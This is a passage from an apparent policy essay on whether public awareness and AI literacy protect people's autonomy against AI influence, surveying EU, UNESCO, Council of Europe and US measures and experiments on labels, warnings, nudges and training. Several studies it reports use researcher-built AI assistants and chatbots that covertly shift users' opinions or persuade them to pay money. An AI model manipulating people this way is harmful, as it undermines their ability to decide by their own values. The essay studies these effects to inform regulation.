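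To use this right, a person must also know that a decision was made. Someone refused a contract knows, but a jobseeker who is never shown a vacancy may not. If the office's app filtered out vacancies entirely by itself, and the effect on Ana was significant enough, she could already ask for the logic behind the decision, without waiting for the AI Act's rules. The other warehouse manager, who has never thought of bookkeeping, would have no reason to ask.

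### Awareness in international texts

International texts address the whole public more than the AI Act does. In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Its principle of "awareness and literacy" calls for public understanding of AI through open education, civic engagement and training, with governments, companies, universities, the media and others sharing the work. The aim is for people to be able to make informed decisions about AI and to be protected from undue influence. This is close to the argument for raising awareness in general terms. But the recommendation is not legally binding, and neither is the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, whose first principle is protecting autonomy.

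The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. Article 7 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life of AI systems. Article 20 requires each party to encourage and promote adequate digital literacy and skills "for all segments of the population".

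Article 20 therefore includes Ana, whom the EU's Article 4 leaves out. However, the convention binds only states and organisations that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, to enter into force. Even then, it would directly oblige only governments. They must apply it to public authorities and to private companies acting on those authorities' behalf, but they have more freedom in how they address the risks from other companies. A government could also meet Article 20's duty to "encourage and promote" with a modest school programme, and a citizen who learned nothing from it would have little basis for a legal claim.

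In the United States, Senators Todd Young and Brian Schatz have proposed an *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act*. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to run a national campaign on AI's benefits, risks and presence in daily life, including ways to recognise deepfakes and chatbots. It is the most specific of these texts because it assigns a task to a named official. But a campaign could easily teach people to recognise deepfakes without teaching them to notice when a list of job vacancies leaves out a whole occupation. A bill also has no legal force until it is enacted, and it lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by the end of its two-year term.

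## Whether awareness changes what people decide

The Senate bill's campaign and the AI Act's notices are meant to make people more aware of AI, but awareness can have three different results. Suppose the man who is trying to stop gambling learns that his betting app times its offers for the hour when he is weakest. The first result is this new knowledge. If he ignores the next offer, he has also resisted the app's influence, which is the second. If he acts on his wish to stop, he has decided by his own values, which is the third.

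A person can achieve one of these without the others. The man could fully understand the timing and still place the bet. Another customer, who enjoys a small bet and can afford it, might become so suspicious that she turns down offers she would have enjoyed. Most studies of awareness measure knowledge or resistance, and very few measure whether people decide according to their own values.

### How much people know

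In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues showed 40 American Facebook users which posts the site's software had left out of their feeds. Twenty-five had not known that software chose which posts they saw. Some had noticed that a friend's posts no longer appeared and assumed the friend was responsible. Forty people are too few for a national estimate, but the mistake shows why knowing about the software matters in friendships as well as in politics and shopping.

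Anne-Britt Gran, Peter Booth and Taina Bucher surveyed 1,624 people in Norway, where nearly everyone is online, for *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* (2021). Sixty-one percent reported little or no awareness of algorithms, and older and less educated people reported the least. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 59 percent of American Facebook users under 30 said they understood fairly well why posts appeared in their feeds, compared with 38 percent of those aged 50 and over.

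People can overrate or underrate themselves in such surveys. In a quiz Pew published in 2023, only 30 percent of Americans recognised all six examples of everyday AI use, and people with more education did better. All this research predates the widespread use of chatbots, so awareness of AI has probably risen since.

General awareness may not help people notice that a system is influencing them in particular. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) tested a short exercise to help people detect microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to an individual's characteristics. The researchers showed 284 British women ten beauty advertisements, half written for extraverts and half for introverts, and asked which ones targeted people like them. Beforehand, some of the women completed a short questionnaire on extraversion and saw their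 score, while the others answered questions about their attitude to technology. The first group classified 90 percent of the advertisements correctly and the second 64 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

A second experiment with 544 people tested parts of the exercise separately. Participants who only read a description of extraversion classified 72 percent of the advertisements correctly, compared with 70 percent for those who read an irrelevant description. Those who also completed the extraversion questionnaire, without seeing a score, reached 83 percent. So people had to think about themselves to improve, and a general explanation of the advertiser's method added almost nothing. This is discouraging for public campaigns, which mostly offer such explanations. The researchers did not measure whether the women who recognised a targeted advertisement found it any less attractive.

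### Warnings about a biased writing assistant

Getting people to resist an AI's influence is harder than getting them to recognise it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant changed both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

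Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, then tested whether a warning would prevent this. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group had an assistant whose suggested phrases favoured the tests, another read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and a control group had no help. On a five-point scale, the opinions of people who used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group's. This shift was larger than the effect of reading the list, so the arguments alone do not explain all of it. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions.

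In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. They warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in opinion.

Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. People who think an assistant is balanced may see no reason to apply a general warning to its suggestions. Williams-Ceci suggests testing warnings that appear alongside the biased suggestions. The experiments measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, so the suggestions' effect may fade, but they do show that a general warning gives little protection at the time.

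### Labels on AI-written arguments

The label "written by AI" identifies the source of a text without explaining how the text might mislead readers. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each person read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told a third of the participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, told another third that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

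On average, the arguments raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. So if the AI label weakened the arguments, it probably removed less than a fifth of their effect. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the small difference. Older people responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, but no other group the researchers examined did.

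Other studies have found that labels make a difference. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews several, including one in which people rated identical arguments as less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, especially compared with when they thought a human expert had. But people may rate an argument as weak and still be influenced by it, and Gallegos and her co-authors measured the change in opinion directly.

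It may also be reasonable to ignore the label. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the arguments, and a sound argument for paying student athletes is no worse because a machine wrote it. The study therefore shows that labels do little to make arguments less persuasive, but it doesn't show that readers lost autonomy. A label would matter more if it gave readers a reason to doubt the content, for example by revealing who had paid for it.

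### Warnings about targeted advertisements

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) asked participants in three studies (of 666, 432 and 669 people) to rate real political advertisements from Facebook. Some of the advertisements matched the participant's personality, and half of those had a pop-up warning that the style seemed tailored to appeal to the participant.

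On a five-point scale of self-reported persuasiveness, matched advertisements without the warning scored 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than unmatched ones. The warning lowered ratings by 0.03 to 0.06 points, and the reduction was statistically significant only in the third study, where it was narrowly so. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning's effect was practically zero.

That conclusion is a little too strong. They treated any effect smaller than about 0.13 points as practically zero, but the advantage of targeting was itself hardly bigger than that. In the third study, the warning removed about 37 percent of the advantage, and the results are compatible with anything from almost none to two-thirds. In the first two studies, the warning left most or all of the advantage in place, but these studies don't establish whether a better warning could do more.

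The warning may even have made the message more appealing, since some people are glad to hear that a message suits them. Participants also had little to object to, because they knew that the researchers had learned about their personalities from their own questionnaire answers. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cite research in which advertisements became less effective when people discovered that the advertiser had used data from elsewhere or inferred facts they had never supplied. The gambler may be more likely to refuse the offer if he learns that the app looked for the hour when he was least able to resist than if he learns only that the offer is "personalised".

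### Nudges that people know about

Many critics assume that nudges work only "in the dark". The review *Nudgeability* traces this assumption partly to the expectation that people who notice a nudge will resent and resist it. If the critics are right, disclosure would be an easy remedy, because a nudge would stop working once people knew about it.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning* (2015), tested this with a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records what treatment a person wants if they become too ill to say. Participants were graduates of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*. The form covered five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube. The researchers filled in the answers in advance, randomly setting the default to either prolonging life or comfort, which meant declining the treatment. Participants could change any answer.

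The researchers told half of the participants about the defaults before they started and the other half after they finished. Everyone then completed a second form with no defaults. The table shows the share of answers that favoured comfort.

| When people chose | Comfort was the default | Prolonging life was the default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
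| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the defaults still worked after disclosure, and they welcome this because it suggests that governments can nudge people openly. But telling people beforehand reduced the gap by about two-fifths, which is a partial success for anyone who wants awareness to protect people from nudges.

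In *'Fear of the Light'?*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues combined 19 studies that compared disclosed and undisclosed nudges and found no difference in how well they worked. The type of nudge and the subject of the decision made no meaningful difference either.

The results may differ partly because "disclosure" covers very different messages. In the field experiment *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, researchers told customers that a nudge was meant to help them choose healthy food, but not that it involved rearranging the products. Fruit sales were about the same with and without this message. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) even found that people followed online defaults more often when the disclosure was proactive. Such messages can make the nudger seem honest and helpful. Loewenstein's participants, by contrast, learned that other people had received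 the opposite default, so they had no reason to treat their own as advice. This could explain why disclosure weakened the nudge more in that study, though nobody has tested this directly.

### What training adds

Training might work better than a warning, which lasts only a few seconds. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

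About 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty ones scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the second group's recommendations were faulty, so if those cases account for the whole difference, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on them.

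In the trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent automation bias. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the bias. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or more.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested help at the moment of decision with 72 physicians trained in AI. As before, three of six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers derived from the ratings of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

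Information about a particular doubtful recommendation therefore seems more useful than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes. But the physicians may have shifted their trust from ChatGPT to the traffic light. That is fine for a patient when the light is right, but it doesn't show that the physicians were relying more on their own judgment. A further trial could make the light wrong in some cases and test whether physicians notice.

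In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people followed wrong AI suggestions more often when the system also gave written reasons, but not when it highlighted the relevant passages. A fluent explanation may make a suggestion look better supported than it is. This matters for the right to an explanation in EU law, which is based on the assumption that reasons help people contest a decision.

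### A tutorial that made people harder to persuade

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, randomly assigned 274 Americans to either a video on the history of AI or a 15-minute game in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the reply that people would prefer. They also see how a model can pick up stereotypes and persuade people with emotional appeals and personalised messages.

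Each participant then talked to a chatbot designed to persuade them. One chatbot asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money from people for no particular cause, and a third helped with a hotel booking while promoting certain hotels as "featured". People who had played the game had 42 percent lower odds of complying. In the video group, 32.4 percent agreed to pay the chatbot that had no cause. If the average effect applied to that chatbot, the game would reduce the share to about 22 percent. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero. Participants also knew that the payments were imaginary.

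The game also raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70. But those ratings did not predict who gave in to the chatbot. So the game increased both knowledge and resistance, apparently without one causing the other. Perhaps players learned something the questionnaire doesn't cover, such as a habit of asking why a chatbot has said something. An employer who gives staff a questionnaire after an AI course may therefore learn little about how they will behave.

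Fan and colleagues acknowledge another problem with the game, which made the charity's chatbot less persuasive as well as the dishonest one. Someone who cares about children in poverty and refuses to give because a chatbot asked has resisted an influence, but may have acted against their own values. Some results suggest that players could still tell the two chatbots apart. Among people who agreed to pay, players promised more to the charity than video-watchers did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). This is weak evidence, because the averages leave out everyone the chatbots failed to persuade.

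In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found across several studies that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical, and their willingness did not come from thinking it more capable or more ethical. The link between knowing less and being more willing to use AI was weaker for tasks that do not seem to require human qualities.

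Most of this evidence compares people who already differ in AI literacy, so it does not show that education would keep people from relying on AI too much. Willingness to use AI is also neither good nor bad in itself, since a patient who stops using a chatbot because it no longer seems magical may lose good advice as well as bad. Still, the finding suggests that companies have a commercial reason not to explain their products too well, which supports the argument for requiring them by law to explain those products.

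### Whether people use their choices

Awareness is of little use to people who never act on it. In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du studied an American programme that let people opt out of advertising based on their browsing. Only 0.23 percent of the advertisements in their data went to people who had opted out, even though surveys regularly find that most Americans dislike such tracking.

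People are much more likely to refuse tracking when a service asks them directly. Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. By most published estimates, a majority of users have refused. Many of them probably knew no more about tracking than the people who never opted out in the American programme, but they could refuse by pressing a button when the question appeared on their screen.

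Small design details also affect whether people consent. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject" button from the first page of a cookie notice increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants, but each saw many notices.

There is less evidence on alternative feeds. In the experiment on X described earlier, about a quarter of participants were already using the chronological feed when the study began, so a visible alternative can attract many people. But the participants were active American users who had agreed to take part, so the figure is weak evidence of how many Europeans use the profiling-free feeds that EU law requires.

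Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues point out that Facebook users have to click "Why am I seeing this?" to get an explanation, and that the explanation is superficial. Low use of the button wouldn't show that people don't care, because they may not have noticed it, or may have learned from one attempt that it tells them nothing they can act on. The same is true of opt-outs, so a regulator who wants to know whether people object to profiling should look at what they choose when accepting and refusing it are equally easy.

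### When an unchanged decision is more autonomous

Awareness can make a decision more autonomous without changing it. This is a good objection to much of this evidence, in which awareness counts as a failure if people carry on as before. Suppose a woman learns that her hospital set the default on her advance directive to comfort. She thinks about it and leaves the answer as it is because she wants comfort. She now understands why that box was ticked, which makes her decision more autonomous by Beauchamp and Childress's standard.

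Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz (2021) similarly argue in *To follow or not to follow the herd?* that people who keep following a nudge once they know about it and how it works signal that they don't object to the choice. Eslami's Facebook users may be an example. When the researchers contacted them again some months later, most were about as satisfied with their feeds as before they learned about the software. They also felt more in control and used the site more actively.

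But following a nudge is not reliable evidence of agreement. Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, asked 1,518 people in the United Kingdom whether they consented to being nudged, and then set everyone's default to donating to a charity of their choice. The default worked as well on people who had refused consent as on those who had given it, and it lowered the welfare of those who had refused.

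Feeling free is not reliable evidence either. The research summarised in *Defaults at Work* found that telling people about a nudge does not usually change how autonomous they feel or how satisfied they are with their choice. Williams-Ceci's participants mostly denied any influence, although their opinions had moved. They can't have endorsed an influence they didn't believe existed, so the objection does not apply to that result. The objection is stronger for the readers of labelled arguments, who knew what they were reading and could inspect the arguments and reject them.

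An unchanged decision has to meet the same conditions as a changed preference. The person must know how the influence worked, be able to undo it easily, and still endorse the choice. The gambler who knows about the timing and still bets at eleven fails the last condition because he wants to stop, while the customer who enjoys an occasional bet may meet all three.

Studies that report only averages can miss changes in individual decisions. In an invented example, an employer enrols 100 staff in monthly charity donations by default, and 60 stay enrolled. A notice then explains the default and where the money goes. Fifteen people who never wanted to donate opt out, and fifteen who had opted out because they distrusted the scheme rejoin. Thirty people have moved to the choice they prefer, but there are still 60 donors, so a researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that the notice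 had no effect.

Researchers could detect such changes only if they knew what each person wanted beforehand. Loewenstein's study allows a rough check, because the form also asked people about their overall goal. More than three-quarters of participants in every group put relief from suffering ahead of a longer life, whatever their default. Among those with the life-prolonging default, telling them about the default beforehand raised the share of specific answers that favoured comfort from 30.2 to 41.2 percent, closer to the goal most of them had stated. Among those with the comfort default, that share also rose slightly, from 46.9 to 50.7 percent, whereas it should have fallen if people had merely been rebelling against the default.

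This is weak evidence that disclosure helped people decide by their own values. The smaller change could be due to chance, and someone who wants comfort above all may still sensibly accept a treatment such as dialysis. The participants were also highly educated, and their answers on the form had no consequences. A better study would record people's goals weeks in advance, as Williams-Ceci's team did with opinions, and then disclose the influence to a randomly chosen half. Later, the researchers would compare each person's decision with their goals and offer an easy way to reverse it.
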